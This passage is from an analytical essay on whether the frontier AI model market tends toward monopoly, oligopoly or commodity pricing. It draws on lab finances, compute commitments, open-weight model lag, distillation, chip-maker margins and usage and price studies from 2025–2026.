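Anthropic has already promised to pay part of such a bill. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations in November, mostly for computing. About half falls due by the end of 2030. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) points out that Anthropic must pay at least $276.2 billion of the total to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. OpenAI's chief executive,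 Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that his company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

The cloud companies' own budgets are as large. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reported in February 2026 that Amazon planned capital spending of $200 billion for the year, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion. By October those plans had risen to about $220 billion, $205 billion and $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Some of this money pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud services, but most of the increase is for AI.

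These sums are not all fixed costs in the formula's sense, because much of the compute will serve customers and a lab can expect to earn revenue from it. Comparing what the labs have actually spent with what they have sold is a better way to judge whether costs are outgrowing the market.

Anthropic's sales have grown faster than its compute costs. By the second quarter of 2026, it was spending only 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, according to Forlini's figures, compared with 67 cents for Amodei's hypothetical lab. OpenAI, by contrast, spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

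Anthropic's reported losses make its position look worse than it is. Its $42 billion loss for 2025 included a $34 billion accounting charge (Dina, 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*). Operating results are a better guide, and those were close to zero in 2026. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million for the third.

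In the third quarter, revenue no longer grew faster than costs. Revenue rose 47 percent, to $17 billion, while operating expenses rose 65 percent, to $17.5 billion. Without a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations, expenses would have risen about 46 percent, almost as fast as revenue. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter.

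The market for frontier models has so far kept up with the cost of making them, and these accounts show no sign that it is shrinking to one firm. Anthropic's growth probably overstates the market's growth, since some of its sales would otherwise have gone to other labs. And if a lab with $17 billion in quarterly sales only breaks even, a newcomer with the same costs and a fraction of the sales would find it hard to compete.

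### Why being wrong by one year can ruin a lab

Building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two, so a lab has to order compute long before it knows how much it can sell. Amodei illustrated the risk with his own company, Anthropic. Its revenue had grown about tenfold a year and was approaching $10 billion at the end of 2025. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion a year later. Anthropic could order $1 trillion of compute a year to match, but if revenue then came to only $800 billion, he told Patel, the company would go bankrupt and no hedge could prevent it. Revenue would be $250 billion if it grew fivefold a year, or $100 billion if the tenfold growth arrived a year late.

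The danger depends mainly on how fast the lab expects to grow. If it orders compute worth a share k of expected revenue, and expects revenue to grow g-fold in a year, then a one-year delay in that growth leaves it with a bill of k × g times its actual revenue. With k at one half, close to Anthropic's recent ratio, a lab that expected tenfold growth would owe five times its revenue, and one that expected threefold growth would owe one and a half times. A company in a slower industry that expected 50 percent growth would owe three quarters of its revenue, which would hurt but would not necessarily bankrupt it.

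Ordering too little compute also hurts a lab. It either loses customers to rivals or serves them with compute taken from research, which makes its next model worse. It can rent more at short notice, but only at a high price. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on such short-term compute, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. Amodei has said that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. He accused unnamed rivals of "YOLOing", or committing huge sums without working out the risk.

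Anthropic now seems to be taking more risk than that interview suggested. According to EconoTimes, it must pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so if sales stopped growing, these payments would take all of its revenue and leave nothing for staff. Customers could also leave. Kahn reports that about 80 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and that in June the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come.

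Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, about twice what it must pay over the following year. A one-year delay in growth would therefore hurt the company but not destroy it. A longer delay would be harder to survive, because its obligations average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030.

One lab's mistake can also hurt its rivals. Once a lab has committed to paying for compute, serving another customer on an idle chip costs it almost nothing, so it gains by selling at nearly any price. If several labs overestimate demand at once, they will all have idle chips, and the scarcity that supports Cournot profits will be gone. The market would then behave much more like Bertrand's until some firms failed or the extra capacity came into use. The fewer firms survived this price war, the closer the market would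 be to having a single winner.

### Who can still enter, and who has left

Several of the world's richest companies and people want to build frontier models, and they can pay the high costs that keep others out. Korinek and Vipra argue that the quick rise of Elon Musk's xAI showed how open the market was to anyone willing to spend enough.

Later events make xAI a weaker example. Between May and October 2026, Musk's SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, Forlini reports. A lab that lacked only chips would have kept that compute. The deals suggest that Anthropic could earn more from it than Musk's own AI business could, which supports Amodei's point that money doesn't buy all the skills a lab needs. But Musk may simply have gotten a good price for capacity he didn't need yet.

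Chips themselves are probably not the barrier. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so a newcomer with enough money could rent a lot before it had to outbid the leading labs. Training data may be harder to get than it was for the first labs. Korinek and Vipra cite a survey which found that 79 percent of American news sites were blocking OpenAI's data-gathering software by 2024. Companies that collected their data earlier had an advantage, though labs increasingly use artificial data, which they can make with more compute.

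Meta is an exception to the formula for a different reason. It came late to language models and gave its Llama models away, because it earns its money from advertising. Under the formula, a firm leaves when its profit from AI no longer covers its fixed cost, but Meta can stay as long as its shareholders tolerate the expense. Its capital budget for 2026 is about twice what Anthropic must pay over the next year. Google can also subsidise its lab from other businesses. The market may therefore have more firms than it can support for years, and the labs with no other business will suffer most.

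Chinese labs have entered the market with far less money. MiniMax and Z.ai both went public in January 2026, and Epoch AI took their costs from the offering documents. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute in the first nine months of 2025, about one twentieth of Anthropic's rate. Z.ai spent $183 million in six months, roughly one eleventh of Anthropic's rate. Neither company was profitable, and Z.ai's research compute alone cost nearly seven times its revenue. The best Chinese models have also stayed some months behind the best American ones. The two companies show that a lab can follow the leaders closely on a small fraction of their budget, but not that it can overtake them.

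Cheaper training methods could in principle let anyone in. DeepSeek, another Chinese lab, reported that the final training run of its V3 model in late 2024 cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. But established labs can copy a cheaper method once they know about it. If it halves the cost of a given model, they can keep their budgets and build a better one, and they will if Sutton's argument is right. So cheaper methods reduce the cost of matching last year's model much more than the cost of matching this year's. OpenAI, for instance, cut the price per unit of output from its GPT-4 series by 92 percent in less than 18 months, while the industry's spending on training kept rising.

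Some start-ups had already given up by then. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders of Inflection AI and most of its staff, and paid the company $650 million for a licence to its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with the start-up Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Antitrust authorities took an interest in the Inflection deal because it might have been a disguised takeover. Korinek and Vipra think an important reason for all three deals was the realisation that rising costs leave room for fewer firms. The deals also moved skilled people to companies that were already large, which raised the cost of entry for the next start-up. The market had become too expensive for labs that couldn't repeatedly raise billions of dollars, but it was not closed to everyone, since xAI was climbing the rankings in the same year.

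Amodei thinks the barrier could fall if AI models learn to build other AI models, because newcomers would no longer need to hire the few people who know how to build them. Patel added that ideas about AI research already spread faster than almost any other technology. Amodei replied that by then AI would be making every other industry easy to enter too, and that this would happen well after the period covered by his forecast of three or four firms. But the expertise could become easy to obtain before the rest of the economy changes, since the labs are trying to automate their own research first. The main cost left would then be compute, which any sufficiently rich company can buy.

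## The view that models become interchangeable and the profit goes elsewhere

If any rich company can build a frontier model, AI models may become a commodity like coal or paper. The profit would then go to the companies that supply the labs or reach their customers.

### The "no moat" memo

The best-known statement of this view is a memo that a Google engineer wrote for colleagues in April 2023. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it the next month in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and Fortune (2023) named the engineer as Luke Sernau. In business, a moat is an advantage that rivals can't easily copy, and Sernau thought that neither Google nor OpenAI had one.

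Sernau drew his evidence from the weeks after the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023. Hobbyists and academics got versions of it running on phones and laptops, and improved them for about $100 each time using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of corrections while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In one test, people who compared a small free model called Koala with ChatGPT preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time. Sernau concluded that Google had "no secret sauce", that researchers who left took its knowledge with them, and that nobody would pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

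Part of this turned out to be wrong. The best free models are now giants too, whereas Sernau thought giant models were slowing Google down and that cheap improvements to small ones would overtake them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (心怡, 2026), a Chinese article on the business of AI models. That is about 200 times as many as the models that impressed Sernau. Customers have also been willing to pay, as Anthropic's $17 billion of revenue in a single quarter shows. Sernau was right, though, that a lab can't keep its methods secret for long.

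The view has gained support as free models have improved. *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026) counted three Chinese models in two months that were nearly as powerful as the best American ones and far cheaper. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fast Company Middle East that "the moat is shrinking". In October the venture capitalist Tunguz judged in *A Change in AI Strategy* (2026) that models had become commodities, partly because OpenAI had cut the price of its Luna model by more than 80 percent. 心怡 compares labs to oil companies, which can't charge ten times as much for crude that is 3 percent purer.

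### Why nobody recovers the cost of training

The theory behind this view dates from 1883, when the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand reviewed Cournot's book and objected that firms set prices, not quantities. If their products are identical, competing on price changes the outcome completely.

Suppose that two labs sell identical models and each has enough chips to serve every customer. Running either model costs $2 per million tokens, the word fragments in which labs measure text, and both labs charge $10. Customers buy a billion of these million-token units a month, half from each lab, so each lab makes $4 billion a month after running costs. If one lab cuts its price to $9.90, it wins every customer and makes $7.9 billion a month, while its rival makes nothing unless it cuts its price too. Each lab gains by undercutting the other as long as the price is above $2, so the price falls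 to $2, the marginal cost. At that price, neither lab earns anything towards the cost of training, so if each spent $5 billion on its model, each loses the full amount.

Such a price war can end when enough firms give up. 心怡 describes one in China in May 2024. Within about two weeks, DeepSeek set its price at a hundredth of GPT-4 Turbo's, Alibaba cut its own by 97 percent, and Baidu made its main models free. Start-ups couldn't afford to run their models at those prices, and at least one, 01.AI, later stopped training very large models. By August 2025 most suppliers were raising prices again.

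Open-weight models make this kind of recovery harder. Once a developer publishes its weights, any cloud company can sell access to the model without having paid for the training, so it can stay in business while charging just above its running costs. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that open-weight releases limit what closed labs can charge for a given quality even if no customer switches to them. The analyst Patience (2026) similarly writes in *Patience on AI* that open models "don't need to win market share to set the price".

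How tight the limit is depends on quality. Suppose that a customer values a closed model at V and a free one at W, and that cloud companies sell the free one at its running cost, c. The customer will choose the closed model only if V − p, its value minus its price, is at least W − c. The closed lab can therefore charge no more than

p = c + (V − W)

If a free model costs $1 to run and a lab's closed model is worth $3 more to the customer, the lab can charge up to $4. If the free model catches up completely, that limit falls to $1, and a lab whose model costs $2 to run loses money on every sale. Here too, a shortage of compute can keep prices higher for a while.

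### What makes models alike

Besides hiring each other's researchers, labs build on model designs from public papers. Some labs also publish their models' weights, which lets everyone else study the models. Learning that something is possible also helps rivals. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first major model trained to reason at length before answering. Several labs produced their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete with them.

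The most effective shortcut is probably distillation, in which a lab sends many requests to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens of output are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, and that the Chinese lab MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models.

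Small copies of R1 perform much worse than the original. On a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent, a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a poorer lab get several times as much out of its compute, but doubts that all the shortcuts together make up for having a tenth of the compute. The large labs also copy the small ones. Even a copier that knew exactly what to do would need perhaps three months to train its model, and the leader would keep improving in that time. Copying should therefore bring rivals to within some months of the leader but not let them catch up, and researchers have measured roughly that gap.

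### How far behind the free models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on an index of tests. In the latest figures, from 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. This gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

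For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one. Epoch AI's earlier average, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

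Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think the gap is closing. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each starting with a breakthrough at a closed lab, and report that the time open models take to match an era's first closed model halves with each new era. But open models took 8.5 months to match o1, and 4.8 and 6 months to match the two closed models that began the era of AI agents, so the last reduction was less than half. Three eras are also too few to establish a trend, and Epoch AI's averages moved slightly in the other direction.

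Test scores probably overstate the abilities of open models. Epoch AI notes that these models do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers aim more directly at the public ones. Cloutier and colleagues concede that Kimi K3 may beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work. Open models are also further behind in some fields, such as cyber skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer delay there than Epoch AI's general average. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a British government institute estimated the cyber delay at four to seven months.

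### What a lead of a few months is worth

A lab can make money from a short lead if it keeps renewing it. Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, accepts that every model soon becomes a commodity, but argues that customers pay extra for whichever model is newest. Anthropic and OpenAI release a new one about every eight weeks, half the time open models need to catch up. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, closed models cost 6.2 times as much as open ones in October 2026 and still took 72 percent of the spending. Nicolas also cites readings of Anthropic's accounts that put its gross margin between 65 and 85 percent, when under pure Bertrand competition it would be close to zero.

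*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) supports this argument, finding that prices have fallen steadily elsewhere in the market but not for flagship models.

Nicolas stresses that the price ratio rose from 4.3 in January to 6.2 in October, but the dollar figures are less encouraging for the labs. Both prices fell, and the difference between them shrank from 93 cents per million tokens to 44 cents. Labs pay for training in dollars, so they had to sell more than twice as many tokens to earn the same total premium, though the market was growing so fast that they may have done so. OpenRouter is also an imperfect guide, because most people who use Claude probably don't buy it there.

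The strategy is profitable if the extra amount customers pay each month for the newest model exceeds what the lab spends on research to keep its lead. If customers pay an extra $3 billion and research costs $2 billion, the lab makes money even though none of its models stays ahead for long. If free models caught up twice as fast, the difference in quality would shrink and the premium might drop to $1.5 billion. The lab would then lose money on the same research.

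Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, predicts that the best closed models will keep becoming able to do more valuable tasks, which would keep the premium high. But Mozilla estimates that open and closed models can both handle tasks of under eight hours, which would mean that only customers with longer tasks need the newest closed model. A lab whose profit depends on its lead needs customers to keep finding work that a four-month-old model can't do.

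To charge a premium, a closed lab also has to be ahead of other closed labs, or at least different from them. Anthropic and OpenAI are about level, and if customers saw their models as identical, they would undercut each other until the premium disappeared, even without competition from free models. Scarce compute and differences in what their models do well protect them, and Amodei's forecast of three or four profitable firms depends on the same conditions. Nicolas's reply is therefore better evidence for an oligopoly than for a single winner.

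### Who profits instead

If the labs lose their premium, profit goes to whichever layer of the industry has the least competition. Suppose customers will pay $10 for a task. The chip time costs $1 to provide, and the lab has another $1 of running costs. If ten labs sell identical models and one company makes all the chips, the chip maker can charge $9. The labs sell at $10, which only covers their costs, and the chip maker earns $8. If there were ten competing chip makers and one lab, the lab would earn the $8. Customers pay a monopoly price in both cases, but a regulator who counted only the labs would see a competitive market in the first case.

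Nvidia is fairly close to the chip maker in this example. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, it had revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, and a gross margin of 74.8 percent. Its operating profit was $77.5 billion, or 67 percent of revenue, while Anthropic made a small operating loss in roughly the same period. The estimate that Nvidia had 98 percent of its market is from early 2024, and Google and others design their own chips. But Nvidia could hardly keep such margins if its customers could get a close substitute in large quantities.

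On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that came close to o1 at a fraction of the price. A week later Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in one day, which Nicolas notes was the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors feared that labs would now need far fewer chips. Cloutier and colleagues say that hardly anyone used R1 for economically valuable work, and the leading labs did not cut their spending. Nvidia's sales kept growing.

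Hyperscalers also gain from cheap models, because they rent out compute whichever model a customer runs. This gives compute suppliers a reason to support free models. Amazon has released Ergo, and Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models. In July 2026 Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter in favour of open weights, which Microsoft and Meta signed. 心怡 points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were missing from the original list of signatories, though OpenAI signed within a day. However, the hyperscalers pass much of their income on to Nvidia. They bought $60.1 billion of its products in the third quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). How much they keep depends on how easily their customers can leave.

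Companies that already reach users may do well too. Google can put a model into its search engine, phones and office software, and if all models are about equally good, few people will look for another. Sernau saw this in 2023 and suggested that Google treat open models the way it treated Chrome and Android, which it gives away to own the platform. Tunguz thinks labs should also try to control the product customers see, and resell other companies' models through it. Free technology doesn't prevent this kind of concentration. Nicolas points out that email and text messaging are open standards, yet a few companies dominate the industries built on them.

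In *Who Wins AI?*, the policy researcher Gahntz (2026) sorts these possibilities into four scenarios by how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Where the profit goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Applications and distribution, as well as compute |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Mainly infrastructure, with an opening for applications |
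| Specialized Frontiers | Not in specialised fields | Low | Firms with their own data in a particular field, as well as compute |
| Big AI | No | High | Frontier labs and compute suppliers |

Of the four scenarios, only Big AI would justify what investors now pay for shares in the frontier labs. Compute and chip suppliers gain in all four, because every model needs chips and computing power to run.

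But they would not gain equally in all four. In a pure commodity market, customers still pay for the chips that run the models, but nobody recovers the cost of training new ones. Most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went on research and training. If labs gave up that work, chip sales would fall unless people used existing models much more, or companies such as Meta and Amazon kept paying for training out of other income. A fall in sales would hurt Nvidia quickly, because its commitments to suppliers have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion.

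## What sales, prices and switching between AI models show so far

Businesses have bought access to AI models for long enough that their purchases provide evidence for or against the three views. If one lab were pulling ahead of the others, its share of sales would keep rising. If a few labs were forming an oligopoly, the leader might change from year to year, but the same few would stay near the top and charge well above their running costs. If models were interchangeable, customers would buy whichever was cheapest.

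### Who has led, and for how long

Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft together took 69 percent of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, which made the market look as if it had already tipped toward them. Within another year, however, 14 companies had models that outperformed the original GPT-4.

The lead in quality has changed hands more often since 2024. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied the use and prices of models on OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. GPT-3.5 Turbo and then GPT-4 each led the paper's index of test results for about a year, but from 2024 no model stayed on top for nearly as long. By November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were tied on Epoch AI's index, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that they charged the same list price for their top models.

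Sales have also become less concentrated. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage shares. It is 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four equal firms. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that the index for AI models fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly the change from two equal firms to five.

Between 2025 and 2026 Anthropic also overtook OpenAI in revenue.

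| Quarter | OpenAI revenue | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2025 | about $3.8 billion | $1.4 billion | 27% |
| Second quarter 2026 | about $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | 63% |
| Third quarter 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion | 63% |

Anthropic's figures come from its prospectus, as Nolan reports. OpenAI does not publish accounts, so its latest figure comes from a person familiar with an investor call, whom Bloomberg quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI's earlier figures are calculated from growth rates in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report.

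According to the same report, the two companies count revenue differently. When a cloud company resells Claude, Anthropic counts the whole sale, while OpenAI counts only its own share of sales through some partners. If a partner kept $20 of a $100 sale, Anthropic would record $100 and OpenAI $80. Anthropic's lead is therefore smaller than it looks, though the reversal since 2025 is probably too large to be an accounting effect. Annualised figures are even less reliable. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

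OpenAI had the most famous product and a large early lead in sales, but Anthropic overtook it within a year. This is good evidence against early tipping, but not against a stable group of two or three firms, because OpenAI's own sales nearly tripled over the same period. In the third quarter of 2026, after Anthropic had taken the lead, both companies' sales grew by almost half, so Anthropic's share of their combined sales stayed the same. If being ahead helped a company get further ahead, that share should have kept rising, although one quarter is too short a period to be sure.

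OpenAI kept pace by releasing new models and cutting prices, but its costs remained far above its sales. *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026), citing documents for investors, reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the quarter, or $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 the quarter before. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15 percent. Both measures exclude pay in shares, and Anthropic's also excludes charitable charges. Customers evidently want at least two suppliers, but investors are paying for much of what OpenAI spends. If they stopped, the market could become more concentrated even though customers were happy with both companies.

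### Different leaders for different customers

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimates that Anthropic receives 55 percent of what businesses spend on connecting their own software to AI models, close to twice OpenAI's share. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) cites this estimate and points out that it misses much of Google's business, because Google includes AI in its office software and cloud contracts.

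Ramp, which handles expenses and corporate cards for American businesses, provides a more neutral measure by recording which AI suppliers its customers pay each month. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) reports that Anthropic took the lead in May 2026 with 41 percent against OpenAI's 39 percent. Kitson's *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (2026) reports from the same data that OpenAI was catching up again by August. Ramp counts paying firms rather than dollars, so a firm with one subscription counts as much as a firm that spends millions. This may explain why the gap between the two labs is so much smaller here than in Menlo's estimate.

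ChatGPT is still well ahead among consumers, though Pejic thinks its lead is shrinking quickly as Google puts Gemini into its search engine and phones. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users. Consumers and businesses each bring in about half of its revenue, and its business sales doubled in the third quarter. These figures imply that business sales rose from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion, while consumer sales rose only from about $4.2 billion to $5 billion. OpenAI has therefore grown fastest in the business market, where it was behind and where customers compare suppliers most carefully.

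Demirer and colleagues found the same split on a smaller scale. On OpenRouter in 2025, no model led in every kind of work, but use within a single kind was often very concentrated. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index was close to 8,000 for translation and between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing. The market may therefore have several suppliers even if each task has a dominant one. This favours the oligopoly view as long as different labs are best at different things. If one model became the best at everything, it could dominate all these tasks.

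### How much a better model gains

Amodei's forecast of a profitable oligopoly depends on how many more customers a slightly better model attracts. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) comes closest to measuring this. It uses weekly figures for 358 model versions from 41 developers on OpenRouter, from February 2024 to October 2026, and matches each version's sales to its price and its scores on independent tests.

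They measure capability in units of one standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a model on sale from the average. If two models have the same price and are alike in other respects, but one is d units more capable, their estimates imply that

share of the better model / share of the other = e^(2.74d)

A model one unit ahead therefore sells about fifteen times as much. The capability of the models people use has risen by about one unit a year, so a lead in time implies a share of sales. The table shows these shares for a market with only two models, and the last column shows what they would be if progress were twice as fast.

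| Leader is ahead by | Leader's share at one unit a year | Leader's share at two units a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 56% | 61% |
| 4 months | 71% | 86% |
| 12 months | 94% | more than 99% |

By this calculation, customers already care enough about quality to give one lab nearly the whole market if it got far enough ahead. That hasn't happened because the best labs have stayed within a few months of each other. If progress were faster, a lab that trailed by the same number of months would lose more sales. If every lab doubled its speed, as METR estimates Anthropic has, a rival four months behind would keep 14 percent of the sales in this example instead of 29 percent.

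The calculation is rough. Zhang and colleagues compare models of all qualities, and customers may care less about small differences between two excellent ones. Their estimate of customers' sensitivity to quality fell from 3.19 to 2.56 after May 2025, when use became concentrated on a few similar frontier models. OpenRouter's customers can also switch unusually easily, because most are software developers who can change models by editing a single line of text. The marketplace's data don't cover ChatGPT subscribers or companies with negotiated contracts.

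### Customers leave models faster than they leave labs

Customers adopt new models quickly. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily use on OpenRouter from January to April 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Use of each new model jumped and then levelled off within a few weeks. Zhang and colleagues later found that when the available models change, half of the eventual shift in use happens in about five and a half weeks.

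Old models lose customers almost as fast. In the paper's data, a frontier version's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period and is down about 96 percent after a year. The marketplace grew about twelvefold in a typical version's first year, so a version still available at the end of that year had roughly unchanged dollar sales. If the marketplace had grown only as fast as the largest labs, that version's sales would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent.

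Such a short life makes it hard to recover the cost of development. At a gross margin of 60 percent, a version that cost $1 billion to develop must reach an annual sales rate of about $3 billion by its fourth week to break even.

The studies appear to disagree about how much use new models take from other companies' models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Fradkin found that use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell sharply, while use of OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models hardly changed. The two Gemini models mostly added new use. But Zhang and colleagues attribute about four fifths of the share that a version loses in its first year to newer models from other companies.

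Much of the difference probably comes from timing. In the first weeks after a release, a lab's existing customers upgrade. Over a year, a leading version faces dozens of comparable models from rivals, and each takes a little of its business. The four-fifths figure also depends on an assumption about how customers substitute one model for another. When Zhang and colleagues assumed instead that a lab's own models compete more closely with each other, its newer versions accounted for about a third of the loss, though rivals still accounted for most of it.

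A lab that loses customers on its old model can win them back with its next one. When a release puts a lab ahead of the other leaders, its capability lead shrinks by about 40 to 50 percent over the following year, but the revenue it gained does not measurably decline. Customers therefore leave particular models within months but are slower to leave the labs that make them. This fits an oligopoly better than a monopoly or a commodity market, provided each lab keeps releasing competitive models.

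Even a very large share can disappear, however. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone accounted for more than 80 percent of customers' spending on models through OpenRouter. Most of that share soon went to Anthropic's next model, but later in the year Google and then xAI overtook Anthropic in the amount of text processed there. February's sales alone were therefore weak evidence that this small market had tipped.

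### Paying several suppliers at once

Ramp's figures suggest that it is common for American businesses to pay more than one AI lab. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9 percent of the businesses in Ramp's sample paid for some AI product in September. In May, about 41 percent paid Anthropic and 39 percent paid OpenAI. If those shares were about the same in September, roughly 24 percent of businesses or more would have paid both labs, which is more than two fifths of those that bought any AI.

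Software developers also use models from several labs. Fradkin found that users of two popular programming tools and two chat apps relied on a mix of models from different labs in each case. Such figures can mislead, because an app with thousands of users may look diversified even if each user relies on a single model.

Demirer and colleagues tracked individual firms on Azure and found that the share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent in mid-2025. Yet most of these firms did more than 90 percent of their work with one model, which looks more like trying out alternatives than dividing the work. Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models in those years, so a firm could use several models and still buy from only one lab.

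A firm that does most of its work with one supplier can still be hard to exploit if it has a second connected and tested, because it can switch quickly when the first raises its prices or falls behind. The Azure figures alone therefore don't show that customers are locked in.

### Falling prices for old abilities

The price of a given level of capability has fallen quickly. Demirer and colleagues tracked the cheapest model that did at least as well as GPT-4 on their index, and found that its price fell about a thousandfold in two years. Zhang and colleagues found a slower decline, of 71 percent a year, partly because they tracked the models customers choose, many of which are not the cheapest. They also adjusted for features such as speed.

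Customers have not saved nearly that much, because they keep moving to better models. Throughout 2025, the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Anthropic charged nearly the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Over the longer period that Zhang and colleagues cover, the average price paid fell by 17 percent a year.

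Labs rarely cut the price of a closed model. Demirer and colleagues found a price change in 1.8 percent of weeks for closed models, compared with 5.5 percent for open ones. A closed model usually keeps its price until a better model comes out, and then loses its customers. The commodity view is therefore right about abilities that are a year or two old, which now cost almost nothing. New abilities have held their price, which favours an oligopoly of labs that can keep producing them.

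A second test is how strongly customers respond to price. Some open-weight models are available from twenty or more cloud companies, which all run the same weights. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a company that cuts its price for such a model by 10 percent gains only about 12 percent more use. If customers chose on price alone, the cheapest company would get all of them. They don't, partly because the companies differ in speed and reliability. If customers don't all choose the cheapest seller of an identical model, they are even less likely to do so when the models differ.

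Usage seems to respond even less to price differences between models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, concludes that models are "not yet a commodity" because many users willingly pay for quality and stability. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model priced 10 percent lower gets about 8 percent more use, which would reduce its revenue by about 3 percent. They suspect that the true response is stronger, since expensive models may have advantages that tests miss. If customers really responded so weakly to price, a lab could increase its profit by charging more. OpenAI's growth after its price cuts also suggests that customers care about price, although it released new models at about the same time.

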